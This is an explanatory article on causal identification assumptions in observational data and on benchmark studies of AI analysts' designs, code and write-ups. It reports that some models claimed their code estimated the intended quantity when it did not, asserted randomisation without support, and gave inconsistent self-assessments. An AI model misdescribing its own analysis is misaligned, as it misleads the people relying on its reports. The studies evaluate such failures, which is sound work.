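# How AI research assistants should state identification assumptions they cannot verify

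## Identification assumptions and why data cannot confirm them

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, such as how many deaths a drug prevents or how much a training programme adds to wages. The cleanest evidence comes from randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the treatment. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later difference too large to be luck comes from the treatment. Often no trial exists, and the analyst has only observational data, which are records of people whose treatment was not randomised. In drug data, for example, doctors and patients chose the treatment for their own reasons, some of which also affect survival. To estimate an effect from such records, the analyst has to add claims about how the data arose, which are called identification assumptions.

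Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, note that people increasingly use language models, and agents built on them, for causal reasoning over observational data. An AI analyst is a language model, or an agent built on one, that chooses, runs and writes up a data analysis. Like a human statistician, it cannot verify the key assumptions from the data, but it can state them so that readers know what its estimate depends on.

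### The effect and the records

In a hypothetical study of a blood-pressure drug, patients are not randomly assigned to treatment. Of the 1,200 who take the drug, 120 (10%) die within a year, compared with 180 (15%) of the 1,200 who do not. The difference in risk is −5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.6 to −2.4, and the risk ratio (the first risk divided by the second) is 0.67.

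These figures compare two groups of people. The effect of the drug is a comparison of the same people under two options. The standard notation for it, which Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, trace to work on randomised experiments in the 1920s, gives every patient two potential outcomes. Y(1) is 1 if the patient would die within the year on the drug and 0 if the patient would survive. Y(0) is the same thing without the drug. The average treatment effect is

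ATE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over the population. In the example it is the share of the 2,400 patients who would die if all of them took the drug, minus the share who would die if none did.

An estimand is the exact quantity an analysis aims to estimate, specified by the type of effect, the treatment, the outcome and the population. The average treatment effect is one estimand, and the average effect among only those who took the drug is another. The two can differ if the drug works better for some patients than for others.

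Each patient either takes the drug or does not, so we can observe at most one of the two potential outcomes. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The effect for each patient is defined using both outcomes, and even careful record-keeping cannot recover the missing one. Researchers need assumptions to fill it in.

### The assumptions, and where each one does its work

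A is the treatment a patient actually took (1 for the drug, 0 for none), Y is the recorded outcome, and X is the set of measured covariates, which are characteristics recorded before treatment, such as age. A vertical bar means "among those with".

*Consistency* means that the recorded outcome equals the potential outcome under the treatment the patient received, or Y = Y(A). It fails if "took the drug" covers doses that have different effects. Researchers usually pair it with a second condition, no interference, which means that one patient's outcome does not depend on another patient's treatment. No interference is a reasonable assumption for blood-pressure pills, but Cinelli and colleagues point to vaccines against infectious disease as a case where it clearly fails, because vaccinating one person also protects the neighbours.

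*Unconfoundedness*, also called exchangeability or conditional ignorability, is the claim that among people with the same measured covariates X, treatment A is unrelated to their potential outcomes, which are how they would fare with treatment, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). This is written Y(1), Y(0) ⫫ A | X, where ⫫ means "is independent of". *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) explains this as the absence of unmeasured confounders, which are characteristics that affect both the treatment and the outcome. For an average effect, it is enough that treated and untreated people with the same X have the same average potential outcomes, which is a slightly weaker condition.

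*Positivity*, or overlap, means that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of receiving each option: 0 < P(A = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x that occurs in that population.

With these in hand, an analyst can turn E[Y(1)], which involves outcomes nobody saw, into something computable. Start by splitting the population by covariates:

E[Y(1)] = Σₓ E[Y(1) | X = x] · P(X = x).

This line is arithmetic and holds without any assumption. An overall average is the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. The next line restricts attention to people who took the drug:

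= Σₓ E[Y(1) | A = 1, X = x] · P(X = x).

Here unconfoundedness does its work. Among people with the same X, the treated are a fair stand-in for everyone. Positivity comes in at the same place, because if nobody of kind x ever took the drug, the average on the right does not exist. The last line swaps the potential outcome for the recorded one:

= Σₓ E[Y | A = 1, X = x] · P(X = x).

That swap is consistency. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, mark the same two equalities in the same way, in a study of predictive-modelling code that language models wrote for child welfare, healthcare and employment. Repeating the steps for Y(0) and subtracting gives the adjustment formula:

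ATE = Σₓ { E[Y | A = 1, X = x] − E[Y | A = 0, X = x] } · P(X = x).

Every term on the right side of the formula is in the records. The raw difference is −5 points. As Ding shows, the raw difference averages the same group-by-group risks, but it weights the treated risks by the treated patients' mix of X and the untreated risks by the untreated patients' mix. The adjustment formula uses one common mix for both.

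When unconfoundedness is in doubt, an analyst may look for an *instrument*, a variable Z that shifts treatment and can be used to estimate its effect. A well-known example is the Vietnam-era draft lottery. Lottery numbers were random, and men with low numbers were more likely to serve in the military, so researchers used the numbers to study how service affected later earnings and mortality. An instrument must change treatment, be unrelated to the potential outcomes, and satisfy the *exclusion restriction*, which means that it affects the outcome only through the treatment. If Y(a, z) is the potential outcome under treatment a and instrument value z, the restriction is Y(a, z) = Y(a) for every a and z. The draft lottery would violate it if a man's number changed his earnings by some route other than military service. Ding has more reservations about another classic instrument, growing up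 near a college, which has been used to study how schooling affects wages. Parents do not choose where to live at random, and the place itself may affect later pay.

Even a valid instrument does not deliver the average treatment effect by itself. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* sets out the usual choice. Analysts can restrict how effects vary from person to person, which is often implausible. Or they can assume monotonicity, which means that the instrument never pushes anyone away from treatment. Under monotonicity a simple ratio,

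( E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] ) / ( E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0] ),

equals the average effect among compliers, the people whose treatment follows the instrument. For the draft lottery these are men who served because of their number and would not have served otherwise. So the estimand has changed along with the assumptions, and a write-up that calls the result "the effect of military service" has hidden the change.

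Another design, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in two groups. It relies on the assumption of *parallel trends*, meaning that the average outcomes of both groups would have moved in parallel without the treatment.

### Two worlds behind the same records

If the records of the 2,400 patients held only treatment and death, either of the following two accounts could explain the data.

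In one world, treatment was as good as random, and frail patients make up half of each group. Chance aside, 15% of the patients who took the drug would have died without it, and 10% of the others would have died with it. The drug's true effect on the death rate is −5 percentage points.

In the other world, the drug does nothing. Frail patients die at a rate of 20% and robust ones at 5%, whether or not they take it. But doctors prescribed it less often to frail patients, so 400 of the 1,200 treated patients are frail, compared with 800 of the 1,200 untreated. Among the treated, 80 frail and 40 robust patients die, for a total of 120. Among the untreated, 160 frail and 20 robust patients die, for a total of 180.

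| World | Group of 1,200 | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug works | Took it | 120 (recorded) | 180 |
| Drug works | Did not take it | 120 | 180 (recorded) |
| Drug does nothing | Took it | 120 (recorded) | 120 |
| Drug does nothing | Did not take it | 180 | 180 (recorded) |

The recorded cells agree, and only the cells that nobody can observe differ. Ding gives an identity showing that such a case need not be very contrived. If a single yes-or-no trait accounts for the whole association, the observed risk difference equals the difference in how common the trait is between the groups, multiplied by the difference the trait makes to risk. Here that is −1/3 × 15 points, or −5 points.

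A statistical test uses only the recorded columns. If frailty is unrecorded, both worlds produce those columns with the same probabilities, so any test on these data is as likely to produce a given result in one world as in the other and cannot distinguish between them.

Recording frailty would help a great deal. In the scenario where the drug does nothing, the adjustment formula with frailty as X gives the right answer, ½ × (20 − 20) + ½ × (5 − 5) = 0. But treated and untreated patients of equal frailty could still differ in some other unrecorded trait, which could hide a real benefit as easily as it could create a false one. However many covariates are measured, the assumption is about the differences between the groups that remain after adjusting for them.

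The example illustrates a general result that Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) restate in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* as the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Without causal assumptions, even the full distribution of what one can observe does not determine what would happen under an intervention. They add that causal assumptions without the observed distribution do not determine it either. An effect estimate needs both, so a report that gives only the data omits one of the estimate's inputs.

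### What a larger sample does and does not fix

A quantity is *identified* if, under stated assumptions, one can write it as a function of the distribution of the observed data. The adjustment formula is such a function. *Estimation* is the later step of computing that function from a finite sample, with a regression, a weighting scheme or a more complex method. Sawarni and colleagues argue that automated systems should be judged on identification and estimation separately. A system that picks a sound instrument and then makes a coding error has made a repairable mistake, unlike one that misreads the whole design, but a single score on the final number can be the same for both.

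The two steps carry different kinds of uncertainty. *Sampling uncertainty* comes from having a finite sample, and the confidence interval measures it. *Identification uncertainty* is about whether the assumptions hold, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. If the study had 240,000 patients in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to roughly −5.3 to −4.7. It would shrink just as much if the drug did nothing, and it would then exclude the true value, zero, with much greater apparent confidence. Ding makes this point about large observational studies in general, where a tiny amount of unmeasured confounding can produce an extremely small p-value for an effect that does not exist. This is part of the argument for the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain a result away.

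In 1990, the economist Charles Manski worked out how much the data establish about the average treatment effect with no assumption about who was treated. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that the records lack only two quantities needed to calculate this effect: the risk the untreated would have faced on the drug, and the risk the treated would have faced without it. Both are probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1. Substituting these extremes gives the lowest and highest average effects consistent with the data.

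In the case most favourable to the drug, all 1,200 untreated patients would have survived on it and all 1,200 treated patients would have died without it. Then 120 of 2,400 die if everyone takes the drug (5%) and 1,380 die if nobody does (57.5%), an effect of −52.5 percentage points. In the least favourable case, all the untreated patients would have died on the drug and all the treated patients would have survived without it. Then 1,320 die if everyone takes it (55%) and 180 die if nobody does (7.5%), an effect of +47.5 points. These two effects are the bounds, and they still rely on consistency and no interference.

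Before anyone collected data, the effect could have been anything from −100 to +100 points. The records alone can only halve that range, because the bounds they give for a yes-or-no outcome are always 100 points wide. A larger sample estimates the two endpoints more precisely but doesn't bring them closer together. This is why *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* distinguishes such bounds from a confidence interval, although both are written as a pair of numbers in parentheses.

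*Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) notes that the bounds also always include zero. This is because data alone cannot rule out that each patient's unobserved outcome equals the observed one, in which case the treatment had no effect on anyone.

Any estimate narrower than the bounds depends on assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) therefore reports the practice of adding assumptions one at a time and showing how much each shrinks the range. In the example, assuming that the drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it gives a range of −52.5 to 0. Assuming instead that treatment was as good as random reduces the range to a single value, −5. The precision of the headline figure thus comes mostly from one assumption about how doctors prescribed.

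*Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* examines a trial of colorectal cancer screening in which some people did not follow their assignment, so even randomisation did not settle the effect of screening itself. Without further assumptions, the bounds were too wide to be very informative. Under assumptions the authors found fairly reasonable, screening everybody would lower cancer risk by at most 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for merely assigning people to screening. This upper limit is useful, and readers can see that it depends on those assumptions.

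Studies of intensive care patients that assumed no unmeasured confounders found that right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure, raised 30-day mortality. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes how Bhattacharya and colleagues computed bounds that allowed for any amount of unmeasured confounding and found either no effect or a protective one. Their analysis used an instrumental variable, so it replaced one unverifiable assumption with another. Whether the procedure appeared harmful depended on which assumption the analyst was willing to make.

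### Which assumptions the data can touch

Positivity is the easiest of the assumptions to check against data. An analyst can count treated and untreated patients with each combination of covariates, and a group that contains only one or the other may violate positivity. With many covariates, though, some groups will lack treated or untreated patients by chance, and the counts alone cannot show whether anyone in them could have received the missing option. Sometimes a known treatment rule answers that question. Ding describes a study of HIV patients in which treatment depended on whether a blood-cell count was below 200 per microlitre. Given that count, treatment is fixed, so unconfoundedness holds trivially while positivity fails for every patient. Confidence in one of these assumptions is therefore no evidence for the other.

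Unconfoundedness is harder to check. Ding calls it "fundamentally untestable" without additional assumptions, because it equates a distribution in the records with one that nobody can observe. Data can still cast doubt on it, for example by showing an "effect" where there should be none. Observational studies had credited influenza vaccination with a remarkable reduction in deaths and hospital stays among elderly people. Jackson and colleagues (2006), whom Ding discusses, looked at the weeks after vaccination but before influenza was circulating, when the vaccine could have done little. The apparent benefit was larger then than during the influenza season. The most likely explanation is that the people who got vaccinated were healthier to begin with.

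Passing such a check is much weaker evidence than failing one. When Jerome Cornfield and colleagues defended the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1959, they reported that smoking had almost no association with car accidents. This was some evidence for their view, but the statistician Ronald Fisher's rival explanation was a gene that led people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Such a gene would hardly have caused car accidents either, so the check could not have detected it. Even interpreting a failed check requires assuming that the comparison outcome shares the real outcome's confounders.

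Adding covariates does not guarantee that the identification assumption holds. In one of Ding's simulations, with a million observations and a true effect of zero, the unadjusted regression gives 0. Adjusting for a variable that shares one hidden cause with the treatment and another with the outcome moves the estimate to −0.2. Nothing in the regression output shows that the second estimate is wrong.

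Data can also contradict the exclusion restriction. Together with a randomly assigned instrument and monotonicity, it implies inequalities among observed frequencies. Ding applies them to an experiment in which randomly chosen physicians received a letter encouraging flu shots. The letter is the instrument, and flu-related hospital visits are the outcome. The assumptions imply a probability of −0.5% for compliers who had the shot, which is impossible, although the calculation ignores sampling error and a value so close to zero could be due to chance. In a trial of two ways to repair a ruptured aortic aneurysm, the corresponding figures were 71% and 63%. Those values are possible, but they don't show that the exclusion restriction holds, because many violations would also leave the figures between 0 and 100%.

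When data contradict a set of assumptions, they usually don't show which one is false. In the flu-shot experiment, frequencies that the assumptions rule out could mean that the letter changed physicians' behaviour in other ways or that monotonicity is false. *Partial Identification of the Average Causal Effect in Multiple Study Populations* describes a similar check across studies. If several studies bound the same effect and their bounds have no value in common, at least one assumption in at least one study is wrong, and people who know the subject have to judge which.

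Evidence from outside the dataset can help show whether an estimate is right when the data alone cannot. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used observational data to estimate how a job training programme affected earnings, which a randomised experiment had already measured. Many standard methods gave answers quite different from the experiment's. In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba reanalysed the data with other methods and came close to the experimental result, but they could know this only because they had that result to compare with. An analyst with only the observational records would have had a spread of estimates and no way to tell from the data which to believe.

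## What AI analysts get wrong and what they leave unsaid

Suppose someone asks an AI analyst whether the blood-pressure drug saves lives. It could treat the 2,400 records as a randomised trial and report −5 percentage points as the drug's effect. That is a design failure, because the assumptions behind the analysis do not fit the way the data arose. If the records included frailty, it could write that it adjusted for frailty while its code never used that column. That is an implementation failure: the code runs a different analysis from the one in the text. Or it could adjust properly for everything on record and report the result without mentioning that unrecorded differences between the groups could explain it. The analysis may then be as good as the data allow, and the failure is one of omission. (Trying many analyses until one is significant is a separate problem.)

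A check that catches one of these failures can easily miss the others. Running the code does not show whether the design was sensible, and the code may be faulty even when the report describes a sensible design well.

### Designs that do not fit the data

Sawarni and colleagues' CausalReasoningBenchmark is the most direct test of how well a model chooses a design. It has 174 questions on 139 datasets, with 120 questions from 73 political science papers and 54 from three textbooks. The system receives each question with a data file and a description of the variables. It must return an estimate and a *design specification*, which gives the full analysis plan: strategy, estimand, treatment, outcome, controls and any instrument or cutoff.

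One question is how voting in a November 2007 election affected voting the following January, among people whose November turnout changed because of a mailing. Because the mailing was randomized but voting was not, the correct specification uses the mailing as an instrument and the effect among these compliers as the estimand. Other questions call for difference-in-differences, adjustment under unconfoundedness, or *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff that determines treatment, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost an election.

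Sawarni and colleagues tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3. It named the right strategy for 141 of the 174 questions (81.0%), but its whole specification was right for only 66 (37.9%). A specification counted as right only if every field matched a reference answer. The controls also had to include everything the design needed and nothing that the treatment could have changed.

| Design | Questions | Right strategy | Whole specification right | Median error of the estimate |
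| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 63 (94%) | 40 (60%) | 9.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 42 (95%) | 5 (11%) | 21.0% |
| Adjustment under unconfoundedness | 40 | 16 (40%) | 12 (30%) | 4.0% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 19 (86%) | 8 (36%) | 50.1% |
| Randomised trial | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 0% |
| All | 174 | 141 (81%) | 66 (38%) | 13.5% |

The model's estimates looked better than its designs, falling inside the reference confidence interval in 83.3% of cases. Someone who checked only the estimates would have missed most of the faulty specifications. Sawarni and colleagues sorted the errors in the 108 failed cases as follows (some cases appear in more than one row).

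| Error | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Left out controls that the design needs | 42 |
| Included controls that bias the estimate | 10 |
| Labelled the effect at a cutoff a "local average treatment effect" | 28 |
| Other wrong estimand | 16 |
| Called an observational study a randomised trial | 24 |
| Other wrong strategy | 9 |
| Wrong treatment variable | 22 |
| Wrong outcome variable | 7 |
| Wrong details of the instrument | 9 |
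| Wrong details of the cutoff, time or group | 7 |

Two rows of this table make the headline figure look worse than it should. The first involves a dispute over labels. In 28 of the 44 regression-discontinuity questions, the model chose the right strategy but called the estimand a local average treatment effect (LATE), while the reference calls it a conditional average treatment effect (CATE). Sawarni and colleagues read this as confusion with the complier effect from an instrumental-variable design. But many economists use "local" for an effect at a cutoff, because it applies only to people near that cutoff. The benchmark's own definitions also treat the estimand as a complier effect when crossing the cutoff changes only the probability of treatment. For example, in a question about the advantage of incumbents in Japanese elections, a reader would learn more from a plain statement that the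 estimate applies to candidates who barely won or barely lost than from either label.

The other row covers the 24 studies that the model classified as randomised trials. All 24 concern the Infant Health and Development Program, an originally randomised study of home visits to premature infants. *Benchmarking Observational Studies with Experimental Data under Right-Censoring* (2024) describes it as a randomised trial with 985 infants. But the file in common use is a 2011 version from which the statistician Jennifer Hill removed every treated child whose mother was not white, leaving 139 treated children and 608 controls. *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effect with Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings and U-Statistic Regression* (2021) explains that this non-random removal imitates an observational study. The benchmark's description lists 25 covariates, the same number as Hill's file,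 so the questions almost certainly use that version.

"Randomised trial" was therefore correct for the original study but wrong for the file. All the treated children in the file have white mothers and many of the controls do not, so a simple difference between the groups compares two different populations. The description given to the model did not mention random treatment. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question led to the error. The model may also have recognised a famous dataset. Either way, it asserted the strongest assumption available with no support from the material it had.

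Hill's file also shows how much a correct specification can leave out. The reference design adjusts for the 25 covariates, but the list in *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effect* omits the mother's ethnicity, which Hill used to choose which children to remove. Adjustment still works in the standard file because its outcomes are simulated and depend only on the listed covariates and the treatment, as *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021) explains. With real outcomes, ethnicity could have been a missing common cause, and a reader could not have learned this from the specification.

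The 24 cases also all come from the same study, so they are closer to one mistake than to 24. Without them, the model's strategy is right for 141 of 150 questions (94%) and its whole specification for 66 (44%). Counting the disputed cutoff labels as correct would raise the second figure to at most 94 (63%), and possibly less, because 45% of all failed cases had more than one kind of error. The model therefore recognised the general type of design almost every time, but got at least part of the specification wrong in more than a third of these 150 questions.

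Some of those errors would matter to anyone using the result. For a difference-in-differences question about gender quotas in parliaments and public health spending, the model used no controls. The reference design requires controls for five earlier characteristics of each country, because countries that adopted quotas might have had different spending trends even without them. In another case, researchers studied whether growing up with sisters changes men's attitudes to gender roles, using whether the next-younger sibling was a girl as an instrument for the share of sisters. The model used no instrument and relied on unconfoundedness.

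That choice is not obviously worse than the published design, which assumes that the next-younger sister affects attitudes only through the overall share of sisters. A reader might doubt that assumption. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that a question can have several defensible designs, although their benchmark accepts only one. But the two designs rest on different assumptions and estimate effects for different people, so a reader needs to know which one produced the result.

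*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models choose a study design without any data. Shi and colleagues gave models the background of a real policy and compared each proposed design with the one in a published paper. The benchmark covers 744 papers, and the main results use the 74 published in 2025, which models were less likely to have seen in training. GPT-5.1 had the best overall score of the models working alone, 0.578 out of 1, but scored only 49.3% for choosing the type of design. Its overall score on the older papers was 0.746, and Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to memory of those papers.

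Shi and colleagues also built a system of cooperating agents that raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665. One agent invents data to fit the proposed design, and another looks for problems, including whether parallel trends hold in the invented data. This can expose a faulty program, but it cannot show whether the trends would have been parallel in the real world. They report three new errors in which the simulated data favoured the wrong method. Their paper also calls parallel trends a testable assumption, which overstates what can be tested. An analyst can compare trends before a policy began, but the assumption concerns what would have happened afterwards without the policy.

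### Code that runs a different analysis

Code that runs and prints a plausible number for the wrong quantity is more dangerous than code that crashes, because the failure is harder to notice. In *CAUSALVERIFY*, Yonghong Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They made 100 synthetic datasets and computed a reference estimate from each with a fixed method. Seven models then wrote code to analyse every dataset. Of the 700 attempts, 426 ran without error, but 66 of those (15.5%) failed the check. Forty gave an estimate more than 50% away from the reference, and 26 gave no usable estimate of the effect.

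The errors included reporting the wrong coefficient, using the wrong time window and confusing the stages of an instrumental-variable analysis. In the last case, a program might print the instrument's effect on treatment where the reader expects the treatment's effect on the outcome. The accompanying text was little help in spotting such errors. According to a simple keyword check, it gave the right direction of effect for 67.8% of the correct analyses and 60.0% of the incorrect ones.

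The 15.5% is a poor guide to how often a current model would fail. One weak model, an older version of Kimi, produced 35 of the 66 failures. Without it, the rate is 31 of 381, or 8.1%, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it was 6 of 94. The rate also depends on the scoring. Zhang and colleagues changed their scoring method after collecting most of the outputs, which lowered the rate from 56.1%. A stricter tolerance of 10% raises it from 15.5% to 27.2%. They disclose all of this, and the models ranked the same under the first and last methods.

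In an earlier trial with four tasks, nine models all produced working code for a regression-discontinuity analysis whose reference estimate was 1.428. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model both returned 5.075. Both had cut down the data before calling a standard statistical package, leaving about 21 effective observations near the cutoff. A user who had asked the DeepSeek model to check GPT-4o's answer would have seen them agree on an estimate more than three times the reference estimate. Agreement between models is weak evidence that an analysis is right when the models can make the same mistake.

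Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate errors in the design from errors in the code. They built synthetic datasets to match the structure of 23 published studies. Nine models each read a description of a study, committed to a design, and then wrote a program to carry it out. Each program ran on 20 versions of the matching dataset. The programs reproduced both the reference estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of runs. When the researchers replaced the model's design with the reference design, that share rose to 51.5%.

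Better designs explain only part of the rise. The reference came with instructions on standard errors, sample rules and units, which the models' own designs often lacked. Claude models had also helped build the references, and without the two Claude models in the test, the rise was from 9.3% to 39.4%. In a later test on six new studies, the rise was from 6.1% to 24.1%. The researchers had fixed all such instructions in advance for only the last two of those studies, and on those two the whole improvement came from the Claude models.

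Much of the remaining 48.5% failure rate seems to come from programs that did not run. When a model's program ran under both designs, 35.9% of results were correct with the model's own design and 98.5% with the reference design. These are selected cases, but they suggest that once the code ran, the main problem was the choice of what to compute.

Two examples from a pilot with one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show why it helps to distinguish the two failures. For a study of the mita, a system of forced labour in colonial Peru, the model's design differed from the reference in four important ways. Its program followed that design faithfully but gave wrong results on all 20 versions of the data, and the sign of the effect changed between versions. Comparing the code with the description would have revealed no discrepancy. For a study of stock prices, the model's design needed at least 120 trading days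 of data before the event, but the dataset had 60 days for each firm. The program stopped with an error instead of substituting another analysis. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but an error is far better for the user than a result from an undescribed analysis.

A user who only suspects an error may not get it fixed by saying so. In another pilot, Zhang and colleagues told three models that their estimates had failed a numerical check, without saying how, and allowed one revision. The models repaired 8 of 36 analyses.

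### When the text and the code disagree

Zhang and Coston compared what models wrote about their analyses with what their code did. The task was to predict risk rather than estimate an effect. In the child-welfare setting, hotline workers deciding whether to investigate a report about a child want to know the risk of another report within six months if they don't investigate. But the records include children whose families were investigated and received services, which may have lowered their risk. A model that learns from all the records can therefore rate a child as low-risk because help worked for similar children. The correct target is E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the intervention for people with characteristics X.

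The other two settings had the same structure. In healthcare, the target was a patient's expected costs without enrolment in an extra-care programme. In employment, the target was a person's expected earnings without job training, and the data came from the training programme LaLonde had studied. Zhang and Coston accepted three solutions. The code could train a model on untreated people only, train it on everyone with treatment as a predictor and then predict with treatment set to zero, or weight the untreated people to represent everyone.

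They tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six of them in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each model answered every prompt 30 times per dataset, for a total of 9,240 responses. A language model scored the responses after one of the researchers had checked samples of its scoring. Nobody ran the code. The seven prompts differed in how much guidance they gave:

- One prompt asked only for a predictive model and gave no guidance.
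- Three "context" prompts explained in everyday language how the predictions would inform decisions and how the intervention might change outcomes. Two of them also stated the target.
- An "estimand and assumption" prompt gave the target in mathematical notation and told the model to assume unconfoundedness.
- A "procedure" prompt told the model to learn only from untreated people and explained why.
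- A "full specification" prompt combined the target, the assumption and the procedure.

Without guidance, the older models aimed at the right target in 36 of 180 employment responses and in none of the child-welfare or healthcare responses. The newer models did so in 117 of 150 employment responses, 34 of 150 child-welfare responses and 3 of 150 healthcare responses. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment results were better because the causal inference literature discusses those data so often. With the three context prompts, which briefly explained the setting, the newer models aimed at the right target in 1,345 of 1,350 responses.

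Many responses described the problem without solving it. When the newer models had no guidance, 86 of 150 child-welfare responses explained that the intervention affects the recorded outcomes, but their code still learned from those outcomes. The same happened in 60 of 150 healthcare responses and 21 of 150 employment responses. Of these, 63 of the 86 child-welfare responses and all 21 employment responses warned that the predictions did not show what would happen without the intervention, but only 25 of the 60 healthcare responses did. Responses with this warning still used the wrong analysis, but they were not deceptive, and a careful reader could ask for a different one.

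A false claim to have solved the problem is worse. One child-welfare response said that its model ranked cases by their risk if nobody investigated, but the code had trained the model on investigated and uninvestigated cases together. With the context prompts, 131 of 1,619 responses from the older models (8.1%) made a misleading claim of this kind or misdescribed their code, compared with 2 of 1,350 from the newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano produced 129 of the 131. This mismatch between text and code seems to be fading, since those are a mid-range model and two small ones, and the newer models hardly ever produced it. But the context prompts had described the problem to the models. With no guidance, 5 of 450 responses from the newer models still made misleading claims.

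Asking a model afterwards whether it got the analysis right is an unreliable check. Zhang and Coston asked the older models how confident they were that their choice of training data avoided the distortion, once as a percentage and once as a choice of categories. Both questions also let the model answer that its approach did not try to avoid the distortion. In 331 of 1,260 cases, the model gave that answer to the percentage question, then gave a confidence rating for the same code when asked to choose a category.

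### Leaving the assumptions unnamed

An analysis can pass most of these tests without giving any reason to believe its assumptions. Sawarni and colleagues' specification has no field for assumptions. Zhang and colleagues ask models to list identification assumptions, but a design can pass or fail regardless of what is on the list. Their check of instrumental-variable analyses covers the calculation, and they note that it does not validate the exclusion restriction.

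Zhang and Coston measured whether models named their assumptions. The clearest results come from the procedure prompt, because nearly every response to it used correct code. Learning from untreated people gives the right target only if unconfoundedness and positivity hold for the option of no intervention, and the prompt mentioned neither assumption. Among the responses with correct code, the older models named at least one assumption in 13 of 534 (2.4%) and the newer models in 95 of 450 (21.1%).

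The average for the newer models hides large differences. Each cell below shows how many responses named an assumption, out of those that used a method the researchers could score.

| Newer model | Child welfare, simplest context prompt | Child welfare, procedure prompt | Healthcare, procedure prompt | Employment, procedure prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 of 29 | 29 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
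| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 27 | 10 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 of 24 | 1 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23 of 29 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

With the procedure prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption 29 out of 30 times in child welfare, the best result for that prompt, and 26 out of 30 times on a second child-welfare dataset. In healthcare it did so only 3 times out of 30. Greater confidence was not warranted there, because the method was the same and the assumption was just as impossible to verify. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite pattern, with its lowest count in child welfare. So a model that states its assumptions in one subject may not do so in another.

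The first column shows that missing knowledge does not explain the omissions. GPT-6 Astra named an assumption in all 24 scorable child-welfare responses when the prompt described the setting and left the method open, but in only 1 of 30 when the prompt dictated the method. Plausibly, a model defends a method when it has to choose one and simply carries out a method it is given. The contrast was smaller in the other settings. With the same context prompt in employment, GPT-6 Sol named an assumption in only 2 of 30 responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 13 of 30.

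When the full-specification prompt supplied the assumption, all 450 responses from the newer models repeated it. This is useful for the record, but it only tells users what they already said. GPT-5, one of the older models, left the supplied assumption out of its answer in 20 of 30 healthcare responses.

The standard for all these counts was low. A response passed if it named one assumption, even if its method needed several and it didn't discuss whether the assumption was likely to hold. "Assuming conditional ignorability" would have been enough. A useful statement for a hotline manager would be that the method treats uninvestigated children as a fair guide to how investigated children would have fared without help, and that this fails if workers investigated children because of worrying details missing from the records. The share of responses that stated their assumptions usefully was probably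 well below 21.1%.

### From risk predictions to effect estimates

In the blood-pressure drug example, predicting the risk of death without the drug depends on the same unverifiable assumption as estimating the drug's effect. The records contain only treatment and death. A model that learns from the 1,200 untreated patients predicts a 15% risk for everyone, which is correct if the drug works and treatment was as good as random. But the same records are also consistent with a drug that does nothing. In that case, only 10% of the treated patients would have died without it, and 12.5% of all 2,400 patients. The estimated effect of −5 points uses the same 15%, subtracting it from the 10% risk among treated patients.

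Besides a prediction of this kind, an effect estimate needs the average outcome if everyone took the drug, so unconfoundedness and positivity must hold for that option too. An AI analyst that estimates an effect therefore has more assumptions to state than the models in Zhang and Coston's study had.

The percentages may not carry over to requests for causal effects, which Zhang and Coston did not test. A model could be more likely to discuss confounding when asked for a causal effect than when asked for a predictive model, which does not sound causal. But most users who want an effect estimate will not explain in the prompt how treatment decisions shaped the data. The results also vary too much across prompts and settings to support a single rate for AI analysts in general.

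Zhang and Coston offer guidelines for people who use these models. A request should describe the quantity of interest in words, then give it as a formula that can be estimated from the data, and state the assumptions that connect the two. It should also identify the outcome, the past decision and the characteristics recorded before that decision, explain how the decision could have affected the outcome, and specify which records to use for training. The user should then check which columns the code uses, which records it trains on, how it weights them and how it produces its predictions. The user should also consider whether anything about the population, the data collection or changes in policy makes the assumptions implausible. For high-stakes uses, Zhang and Coston recommend a separate plan for assessing possible harms, since a valid prediction does not show that anyone should act on it.

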